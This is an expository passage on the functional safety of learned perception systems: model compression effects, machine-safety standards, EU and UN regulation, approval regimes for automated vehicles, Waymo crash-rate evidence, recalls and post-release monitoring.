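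Developers also have to quantise the values that the network calculates from each picture. They run sample pictures through it, record the range of these values, and choose quantisation steps that cover that range. If a later picture produces a larger value, the device reduces it to the top of the range. If the sample pictures show only a dim workshop, a guard may therefore fail when someone opens a door to bright sunlight.

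Rounding a model's weights matters most for images near the decision threshold. Suppose a toy detector reports a person when $0.3017a - 0.3023b$ is above zero. For $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.897$, the score is about 0.0004, so it reports a person. Rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.004, the weights become 0.300 and 0.304, the score falls to about −0.0027, and the detector no longer reports a person. A clearly visible person usually scores far above the threshold, so the people most at risk from rounding are those who were already hard to detect.

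To prune a network, developers typically set its smallest weights to zero, retrain it so that the remaining weights compensate, and repeat until accuracy falls too far. Removing 80% of 250,000 weights leaves 50,000, but the device must also store their positions. At one byte per weight and one per position, the network takes up 100 kilobytes. Many small processors run such a network no faster, because they still multiply by the zeros. Removing whole groups of weights avoids this, but usually reduces accuracy more. Retraining favours common cases, so it does little to restore recognition of rare ones, such as someone kneeling to pick up a tool.

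An unchanged accuracy can hide these losses. In this invented test, a network and its compressed version each miss 10 of 10,000 people:

| | Compressed version detects | Compressed version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Original detects | 9,984 | 6 |
| Original misses | 6 | 4 |

The original and compressed models both have a miss rate of 0.1%, but the compressed model misses six people whom the original detected. If all six were kneeling, compression has created a new hazard without changing the overall miss rate.

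Testing the compressed version directly takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show that it misses at most 1 person in 1,000. Developers could instead reuse the original's test results and show that compression rarely loses a detection, but this takes more testing. For the same limit, they could show that the original misses at most 1 person in 2,000 and that compression loses at most another 1 in 2,000, and each claim takes about 6,000 encounters without a failure. Comparing the two versions is still a good way to find problems, because nobody has to label the pictures first.

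### Cheaper hardware and smaller networks

Some researchers think less precise calculation can make a network more robust. *Defending with Errors* (2022) proposed approximate computing, in which a circuit tolerates small arithmetic errors to save time and energy, as a defence against attacks on image classifiers. The errors may disrupt an attack designed for exact arithmetic. However, an attacker who owns the same device can design the attack on it, so this benefit may not last.

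In *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) compared three processors rented by the hour, the P100, V100 and L4. The P100 and V100 are general data-centre processors, while Nvidia sells the L4 for running networks that are already trained. The researchers trained one type of network on three datasets of small images, using 1,000 combinations of settings for each pairing of processor and dataset. They then attacked 100 images in each trial.

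| Processor | Price per hour | Power | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | $2.55 | 250 W | 900 GB/s |
| P100 | $1.60 | 250 W | 732 GB/s |
| L4 | $0.81 | 72 W | 300 GB/s |

The choice of processor had little effect on accuracy, with or without an attack. In the 2025 thesis version of the study, Meyers reports that the L4 increased survival time, the computing time before an attack succeeds, by 20% and cost 75% less than the V100, although the prices in the study give a saving of 68%. He concludes that low-cost, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without reducing accuracy.

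The evidence supports the claim about accuracy better than the claim about robustness. Under attack, accuracy on all three processors fell to the level of random guessing, about 10% for images in ten classes and 1% for images in 100. A 20% longer survival time means that an attack that took 10 milliseconds now takes 12, which offers no practical protection. The team also tested different levels of image precision only on the L4, so the processor may not be the cause of the difference. The L4 is low-power only by data-centre standards, since its 72 watts would drain a small battery in minutes. The study therefore gives developers no reason to skip tests on their own chip.

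Redesigning a network can work better than shrinking an existing one. Ranjbar's team describes two programs that look for intrusions in a car's internal messages. The newer one, TENET, has 94.6% fewer parameters than its predecessor, INDRA, and produces a result in about half the time, but misses about a third fewer attacks. The programs analyze messages rather than images, so these figures do not apply to a person detector, but they show that a smaller network is not necessarily worse.

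### Which standard applies to which product

| Standard | Products | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Any electronic safety system without a standard of its own | SIL 1 to 4 |
| ISO 13849 | Control systems of machinery | Performance levels a to e |
| IEC 62061 | Control systems of machinery | SIL 1 to 3 |
| IEC 60730 | Automatic controls in household appliances | Classes A to C |

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and hardly mentions learned software. Morikawa and Matsubara point to a table in the standard that advises against using AI to correct faults, because such a system reconfigures itself while running. That objection does not apply to a person detector with fixed weights, but the standard offers no method for assessing one.

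The third edition will be more specific, and its draft uses the technology classes described earlier. It will apply to Class I software, which engineers can assess by existing methods, and to Class II software only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, the draft mentions only that the hardware running the software can have a SIL. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Since ISO/IEC TS 22440 is also unfinished, a deep network installed above a saw currently has no complete route to compliance with IEC 61508.

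A machine maker can choose between ISO 13849 and IEC 62061. ISO 13849 permits at most $3 \times 10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour at performance level c, $10^{-6}$ at d and $10^{-7}$ at e. Level d has the same upper limit as SIL 2. The 2021 edition of IEC 62061 extended the standard to non-electrical technologies and introduced a functional safety plan. Neither change helps an engineer judge a trained network. Both standards call for developers to specify software, review it and test it against the specification, which leaves the same gap as in ISO 26262.

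IEC 60730 classifies control functions by their role in safety. Class A functions, such as an ordinary room thermostat, are not relied on for safety. Class B functions, such as a thermal cut-out, keep an appliance from becoming unsafe. Class C functions prevent special hazards, such as an explosion in a gas burner. For classes B and C, the standard requires checks of the processor, memory and clock while the appliance is running. Like the checksum described earlier, these checks do not reveal a badly trained network. For most household products, the simplest solution is to leave the Class B or C function to a conventional cut-out and use the learned model only for comfort.

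### European law

Under the AI Act, a safety component in a product is high-risk if certain EU product laws require an outside body to assess the product. Regulation 2026/1744 adds that an assessment required only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as use of the radio spectrum, does not count. Almost all connected devices contain a radio, so this exclusion will usually keep an ordinary smart lock outside the high-risk rules. The rules still cover a medical monitor that needs an outside assessment.

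The same regulation postponed the rules until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and until 2 December 2027 for the separate list of high-risk uses, such as some biometric systems. A manufacturer that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the applicable date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep an old network even when a retrained one would be safer.

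The European Union has removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk requirements and instructed the European Commission to write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover matters such as data, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments of the AI component and the complete machine.

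Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that the change leaves workers' legal protection uncertain for two years. Manufacturers may follow AI standards in the meantime, it argues, but standards cannot replace legal protection. The machinery change is only partly responsible for this gap, because the postponement alone would have delayed the AI Act's requirements until August 2028.

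The Machinery Regulation will also protect workers from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive. It requires an outside body to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* notes that the regulation also covers software that serves as a safety component. It is unclear whether the assessment requirement applies to a network with fixed weights, which acquired its behaviour through machine learning but does not evolve in the everyday sense. Until authorities or courts settle the point, it is safer for manufacturers to plan for the assessment.

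For control systems with self-evolving behaviour, the regulation also requires manufacturers to enable recording of data about safety decisions and to keep the data for a year. A guard that makes ten decisions a second makes 72 million in 2,000 hours. At one byte each, these records would fill 72 megabytes, far more than a small chip can hold, so the device would have to send them elsewhere or keep only the important ones.

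The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network, although medical devices have their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027, including designing products securely and providing security updates for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. High-risk AI systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements will also count as meeting those of the AI Act.

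Security updates can conflict with functional safety, because a tested device should not change. The Cyber Resilience Act reduces this conflict by requiring manufacturers to separate security updates from new functions where technically feasible. A manufacturer can then repair the radio software without replacing the neural network, but must still check that the repair has not slowed the detector.

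### A machine guard from hazard to release test

Suppose the workshop saw is automatic. A conveyor feeds in planks, and workers step into the danger zone about four times an hour to clear offcuts. The hazard is that the blade keeps turning while a worker is there. ISO 13849 rates a hazard by the severity of the injury, the frequency of exposure and the possibility of avoiding harm. The blade could amputate a hand, exposure is frequent, and workers can often see the blade and step back. This combination requires performance level d, which permits fewer than $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour.

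Morikawa and Matsubara propose deriving the miss rate with a rule from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people near machines:

$$P > 1 - \frac{L}{D}$$

$P$ is the required probability of a safe answer, $L$ is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour, and $D$ is the number of demands per hour. The detector may therefore miss at most

$$\frac{L}{D} = \frac{10^{-6}}{4} = 2.5 \times 10^{-7}$$

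or one person in 4 million. By the zero-failure rule, showing this takes 12 million encounters without a miss. One saw with 32 encounters a day would need about 1,500 years of working days to produce them, and this calculation leaves nothing for failures of the battery, relay or brake. The detector cannot be the only protection.

The developers therefore add a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the saw when something interrupts them. It meets level d with conventional electronics. But planks interrupt the beams too, so the curtain has to ignore interruptions while a plank passes, and the learned detector protects anyone who enters at that moment. The developers reserve half the permitted failures for the curtain, relay and brake, and the other half for people the detector misses. If somebody enters beside a plank once in 2,000 running hours, the highest miss rate is

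$$\frac{5 \times 10^{-7}}{1/2{,}000} = 0.001$$

Showing this takes about 3,000 encounters. The result depends on how workers behave. If they discover they can slip in behind a plank and do so once a week, demands become 50 times as frequent, the limit falls to 1 in 50,000, and the test needs 150,000 encounters. The developers need to observe real workshops before they rely on the figure of 3,000.

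They then run the release test on the final device, with its compressed network, lens, battery and software:

1. They remove the blade and stage 100 encounters at each of 30 saws, with different people, clothes and postures. A plank is always present, because it may hide part of the person.
2. They include sawdust on the lens, bright sunlight, aged sensors and nearly empty batteries in realistic proportions.
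3. They run recorded pictures through both the device and the original network, and examine every person whom only the original detects.
4. They measure the longest response time, including on a hot day when the chip may slow down.
5. They disconnect the radio, cover the lens and remove the battery, and check that the saw stops each time.

The response time determines how far the danger zone must extend. Suppose the detector needs three pictures at 0.1 seconds each, the saw waits 0.3 seconds for a missing "all clear" signal, and the blade takes 0.5 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers almost 1.8 metres in those 1.1 seconds. If the chip takes 0.2 seconds per picture when hot, the zone must begin about half a metre further out, and a test on the developers' own computer would not reveal this delay.

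Thirty saws are too few to rule out poor installation. If 1 sensor in 100 points the wrong way and misses everyone, the average miss rate is ten times the limit, yet there is a 74% chance that all 30 sensors point the right way. The saw should therefore not start until the installer has walked through marked points and been detected at each one.

One miss in the 3,000 encounters would not rule out the detector, but the developers would need about 4,700 encounters in total to support the same limit, and they would have to find out why the miss happened. Even if the detector misses nothing, the assessor must still decide whether a trained network may be part of a level d function. If the assessor refuses, the developers can enclose the conveyor in a tunnel too narrow for a person to enter, which would make the detector unnecessary.

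## Approval, monitoring and crash records of automated vehicles

In Europe, a manufacturer needs approval from a public authority before it can sell a driverless car. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own cars, and the federal regulator intervenes if a car later proves dangerous. The new international rules require a safety case rather than compliance with a particular standard. ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 can help a manufacturer build that case, but following them is not enough for approval.

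### The UN rules of 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted its first rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, governments voted on the same rules twice because two treaties cover the subject. Under a 1958 agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the other member countries without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to accept each other's approvals.

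UN Regulation 185, the version for the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted and take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, or at least 13, object by then. Manufacturers therefore cannot obtain an approval under the regulation before the end of January 2027. Global Technical Regulation 26, the version for the 1998 agreement, does not bind anyone directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting the rules and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot.

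Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes the safety case as the draft's central element. The manufacturer must define the operational design domain (ODD) of the automated driving system (ADS), identify the hazards, and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, combine simulation with track and road tests, record safety-related data in the car, and report dangerous events after release. The performance requirements are general, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The draft sets no numerical limits and prescribes no technology.

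Japan's representative told the World Forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. This choice makes sense because developers could train a network to pass any fixed set of tests, and passing them would be weak evidence of how the vehicle drives in other situations. But without fixed criteria, two authorities can reach different verdicts on the same safety case, and mutual recognition then lets a manufacturer use the more lenient verdict to sell in all the participating countries.

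The text also has gaps that governments are trying to close. GlobalAutoRegs summarises working papers for a meeting in Sydney in October 2026, which include a British list of requirements that have no matching assessment instructions. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with the European Transport Safety Council, want to clarify what happens when a car hands control back to its user. If the user is not ready in time, they want the car to abandon the handover and bring itself to a low-risk state. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls the rules a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

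### Approval in the European Union

The European Union has had its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the approval authority assesses the manufacturer's safety concept, audits its safety management, and uses spot checks and tests to verify that the car matches the documents. The safety concept must protect people from unreasonable risk under "fault" and "non-fault" conditions. This roughly matches the division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so evidence prepared under those standards is useful for the application. When the authority grants approval, it accepts the remaining risk for the car's entry into service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

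The regulation lists traffic situations for the tests and requires manufacturers to derive more from the ODD. Its examples include a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, the situation that Uber's software could not handle in Tempe. The manufacturer may keep its most confidential safety analyses on its own premises, but must give the authority access to them and preserve them for ten years after production ends.

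Until recently, a manufacturer could register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year under this scheme. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes unlimited numbers possible, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space at up to 30 km/h. But it also adds technical requirements, including that the car avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path.

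The valet parking tests use the "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a detector cannot find a crawling toddler, the manufacturer could specify a standing child, and the car could then pass every listed test. The authority can prevent this because it sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand more scenarios. The older part of the regulation also asks for special attention to children and prams in car parks. However, an authority that only repeated the listed tests would not learn whether the car detects anyone smaller than the specified object.

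### The United States, Britain and China

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which by law have to be specific and objective. Because the standards were written for cars with drivers, NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a project that examined 81 of them to see how they apply to automated vehicles. Neither the certification nor the project amounts to federal approval of the perception system. Sidley, a law firm, notes that there is no federal regulation for automated driving and considers it almost certain that the United States will not write the UN text into its own rules.

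States fill part of the gap in federal regulation. In California, for example, a company needs permits from the motor vehicle department and the utilities commission before it can carry paying passengers without a driver. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would replace the state rules with a federal framework. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and monitoring, but the comment period runs until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

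Self-certification lets a company release an improvement without waiting for approval from an official who may understand the network less well than its developers do. But it also means a car can be driven on public roads before anyone independent has examined the safety argument. The federal regulator's main power is to seek a recall, which it can do only after someone has found a defect.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle before it can drive itself, and a named company is responsible for how it drives. The Act requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or reading messages. In 2025 the government said it intended to bring the whole Act into effect in the second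 half of 2027, with small pilot services earlier.

China helped write the UN rules and is adding stricter ones of its own. Its ministry told Xinhua that mandatory national standards would set more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which may call on a driver to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not depend on one (*China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026). 王 reported in June 2026, in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, that the drafters had finished the standard and that it was going through approval. The new rules add standardised test scenarios and stronger requirements for user training.

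| Place | Who decides before sale or use | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties to the 1958 agreement | An approval authority, whose decision other parties recognise | Regulation 185 can take effect at the end of January 2027 |
| European Union | An approval authority | In force, with a limit of 1,500 vehicles per type a year for most uses |
| United States | The manufacturer for sale, the states for operation | No federal regulation on automated driving |
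| Great Britain | The government | Act passed in 2024, full effect planned for late 2027 |
| China | The government, using mandatory standards | Standard in the approval procedure in June 2026 |

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has produced most of the published evidence. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo employees, compares the company's cars with human drivers. It covers miles driven with no one behind the wheel up to the end of January 2025. The Waymo crashes come from reports that NHTSA requires of every operator, and the human benchmark comes from crash records for the same cities, vehicle types and road types.

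Compared with the human benchmark, the fleet had significantly fewer crashes with a reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The fleet had 96% fewer of these with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). It also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and it did not do significantly worse than the benchmark in any of the 11 crash types.

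Critics can fairly object that the company supplied both the researchers and the mileage. The benchmark also needs correcting, because people do not report every crash to the police, while operators must report even minor ones. Suppose a fleet has 20 injury crashes over a distance in which police records show 100 for human drivers, a reduction of 80%. If a third of human injury crashes never reach the records, the true human figure is 150 and the reduction is 87%. With a difference this large, no plausible correction would make the fleet's crash rate higher than that of human drivers.

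Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used them in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 2 claims for bodily injury, compared with an expected 26 for human drivers. That is a reduction of 92%, but with only 2 claims, a rough calculation suggests that the true reduction could be anywhere between about 72% and 99%. Claims also leave out crashes for which nobody holds the car's owner liable.

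Neither study provides much evidence about deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 54% chance of covering that distance without a death. The results also come from one company's cars in a few mostly warm cities, and the software changed several times during the period studied. They are strong evidence that those cars injured fewer people there than average drivers would have. Separate crash data would be needed to assess a competitor's cars with different sensors, or the same cars in a snowy city.

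### Recalls and investigations

An American recall does not usually bring driverless cars back to a workshop. The company changes the software remotely and files a report that the earlier version was defective. Three recalls of 2025 show how differently a car can fail:

| Recall | Vehicles | What went wrong | What the new software changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Avoidance of such barriers |
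| Zoox, May 2025 | 270 | A car wrongly predicted that another vehicle would keep moving, and the two collided | Prediction of other vehicles' movement |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passed school buses that had stopped with their warning signals on | Behaviour around stopped school buses |

A chain across a driveway is a typical perception problem because it is thin, hangs in the air and covers few points in a camera image or lidar scan. The Zoox crash in Las Vegas is more like the Tempe crash. The system had detected the other vehicle but predicted that it would keep moving, and it stopped instead, so a better detector alone would not have helped.

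The school bus case is the most instructive of the three because it shows why a software remedy needs testing. Waymo had updated its cars by the middle of November 2025, before it filed the recall, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further illegal passes after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026. Engineers can change how a car responds to the recorded incidents, and the car may still fail to stop for a bus that stands at another angle or whose signals come on late.

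That same month, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a large parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street beside a school at the start of the day. The car could have reacted faster than a person would and still have been driving too fast given what it could not see.

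Investigations also cover systems that rely on a supervising driver. In October 2024 NHTSA began examining whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving system detects and responds properly to glare, fog or dust that blinds its cameras. The agency had reports of four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. A second investigation, opened in October 2025, covers about 2.9 million Teslas and examines reports that the system ran red lights or drove the wrong way. Opening an investigation means only that the regulator considers the reports worth examining.

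### What an average can hide

Waymo's cars hit nobody while illegally passing school buses, so the passes did not add to the company's injury rate. A crash rate counts only hazards that led to harm. The passes were still a serious hazard, because the stopped bus is there to protect children who may step out from in front of it.

Even when a hazard does cause injuries, they can be too few to notice in the total number of crashes. Suppose human drivers would have 200 injury crashes in 50 million miles and a fleet has 40, a reduction of 80%. Allowing only for chance, the confidence interval runs from about 73% to 86%. If the fleet's detector also misses everyone under an open umbrella, and this causes two more crashes, the reduction becomes 79%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

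Rare situations may not occur often enough to be tested. If a car meets a person lying in the road once in 5 million miles, a fleet will have about ten such encounters in 50 million miles. Handling all ten safely would show with 95% confidence only that the car fails in fewer than 26% of such encounters. The average crash rate mostly reflects ordinary traffic, where a machine has an obvious advantage because it never gets tired.

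Those who favour crash rates can answer that the public wants to prevent injuries. A crash rate includes hazards that no engineer thought of, and it compares the car with human drivers, the realistic alternative. If a fleet has 80% fewer injuries than human drivers, keeping it off the road until engineers have resolved every hazard would allow crashes it could have prevented. This is a strong argument for continuing to operate while repairing the defect, as long as the operator can restrict the cars where the hazard occurs, but a much weaker one for leaving the defect unrepaired.

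### What a complete safety case can hide

A safety case can address every hazard on the list and still rest on a wrong assumption about how often one of them occurs. Suppose a case depends on 50 claims about matters such as miss rates, reaction times and the share of drivers who notice a warning. If each claim has a 99% chance of being true and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are true is about 61%. Not every false claim leads to a crash, but the example shows why the number of documents is a poor predictor of injuries.

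The way people write safety cases adds to the problem. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the British self-driving company Wayve, note that developers sometimes write the argument only to document decisions they have already made. They recommend a newer approach called Assurance 2.0, which requires developers to look for defeaters, meaning specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the claim "the detector finds pedestrians in rain", one defeater is that umbrellas change pedestrians' outlines. Developers must then refute the defeater with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This makes the argument more honest, but it still leaves out any defeater the developers fail to think of.

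The argument for a safety case is that it exists before anybody gets hurt, when a new company or a new version of the software has no crash record. It also helps engineers work out what to repair. If the crash rate doubles, they are warned of a problem but cannot identify it from the rate alone. A safety case links each hazard to its requirements, data and tests, so investigators have somewhere to start.

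Safety cases and driving records are most useful when developers check one against the other. China and the United States had about 8,000 private robotaxis at the end of 2025, according to an International Energy Agency report cited by The Korea Herald. If a fleet of that size drives 15 hours a day and its safety case allows one needless hard braking in 10,000 hours, the operator should expect 12 such events a day. If the cars record 60, some part of the safety case is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. Operators can make this comparison within days, whereas comparing deaths would take years.

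### Collecting data from the field

ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on the period after release. Besides the field data, re-evaluation and retraining mentioned earlier, the chapter covers planning, technical safety measures, guidance against misuse, and redeployment of the retrained model.

A pedestrian detector's output omits the people it missed, so an operator who saves only emergency stops and collisions will collect many false alarms and hardly any misses. Engineers could compare the camera's detections with the lidar's and save every case where they differ. They also need people to review a random sample of ordinary driving, because both sensors may miss the same person.

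Salako and Muhammad say that a useful log records the software version, driving conditions and inputs for every decision of a safety monitor, because analysts need these details to judge later whether the decision was right. The log also has to count both errors and demands, which are the decisions that involved a real danger. In their invented example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one narrow set of conditions, with two missed dangers and two false alarms. If only 20 of those decisions involved a real danger, the monitor missed a tenth of the dangers, even though its overall error rate was 4 in 50,000.

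Serious crashes are too rare to guide day-to-day decisions, so regulators are looking for earlier signs of trouble, called safety performance indicators. The European Commission presented research on these indicators at the Sydney meeting. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the researchers used recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measurements separate crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, which means that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous by this measure than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time. The time remaining before a collision scored 0.832. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect measurement would score 1.

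A crash indicator can be too inaccurate to judge single journeys and still reveal a trend. Suppose an indicator flags 80% of journeys that end in a crash and 20% of those that do not, and that 1 journey in 10,000 ends in a crash. In a million journeys, it would flag 80 that ended in a crash and almost 200,000 that did not, or about 2,500 false warnings for each crash. But if the share of flagged journeys rises from 20% to 25% in the week after a software update, the engineers have good reason to investigate the update. They would first have to confirm that the indicator works for automated cars, which may keep different distances than human drivers do.

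### From a field report to new software

Suppose the fleet's data show several near misses with people under umbrellas. The engineers first evaluate the risk by asking how often cars meet such people, how often the detector misses them, and what else would prevent a collision. They then re-evaluate the safety case. The near misses are a defeater for the claim that the detector works in rain, and for every claim that depends on it.

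If the risk is too high, the quickest countermeasure is to shrink the operational design domain (ODD) by keeping the cars off the road in rain. Retraining takes longer. The European Commission has proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, which makes sense when every car runs the same software. Without such a plan, a company that suddenly has to stop 8,000 cars may have no safe place to park them.

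The engineers add pictures of people with umbrellas to the training data, train a new version, and run both new and earlier tests on it. Whether they need permission to release it depends on where the cars operate. In the EU, according to EUR-Lex, the software's identification must change whenever a new version alters a function the regulation covers, and the manufacturer must notify the authority of changes to the sensors, which the authority then assesses. A manufacturer whose system keeps learning in use must also document how it processes the data. In the United States, a company can normally release the new version on its own responsibility. Advance approval delays good repairs as well as bad ones, so a dangerous old version may stay in use longer. An authority can reduce the delay by agreeing beforehand which tests a repair must pass.

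A careful operator redeploys in stages. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a small fleet starts and its safe operation justifies each increase in exposure. If 100 cars run the new version for 15 hours a day, they accumulate 10,500 hours in a week. By the zero-failure rule, a week without needless hard braking implies a rate below about one event per 3,500 hours. A week of driving is far too little to support a claim about deaths, but it would expose a gross error before the other 7,900 cars received the new version.

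The cause of a failure is harder to find with the end-to-end designs described earlier. In its paper for the Sydney meeting, Japan warns that engineers may have trouble reproducing a failure of such a system, and that investigators may not find its root cause. Japan also acknowledges the designs' advantages, including flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps. It proposes to identify the issues first and then decide whether the UN rules need specific requirements. Until regulators settle that question, an authority that receives a retrained end-to-end system has little basis for checking only what the retraining was meant to change, such as the response to umbrellas, because any part of the car's driving may have changed.
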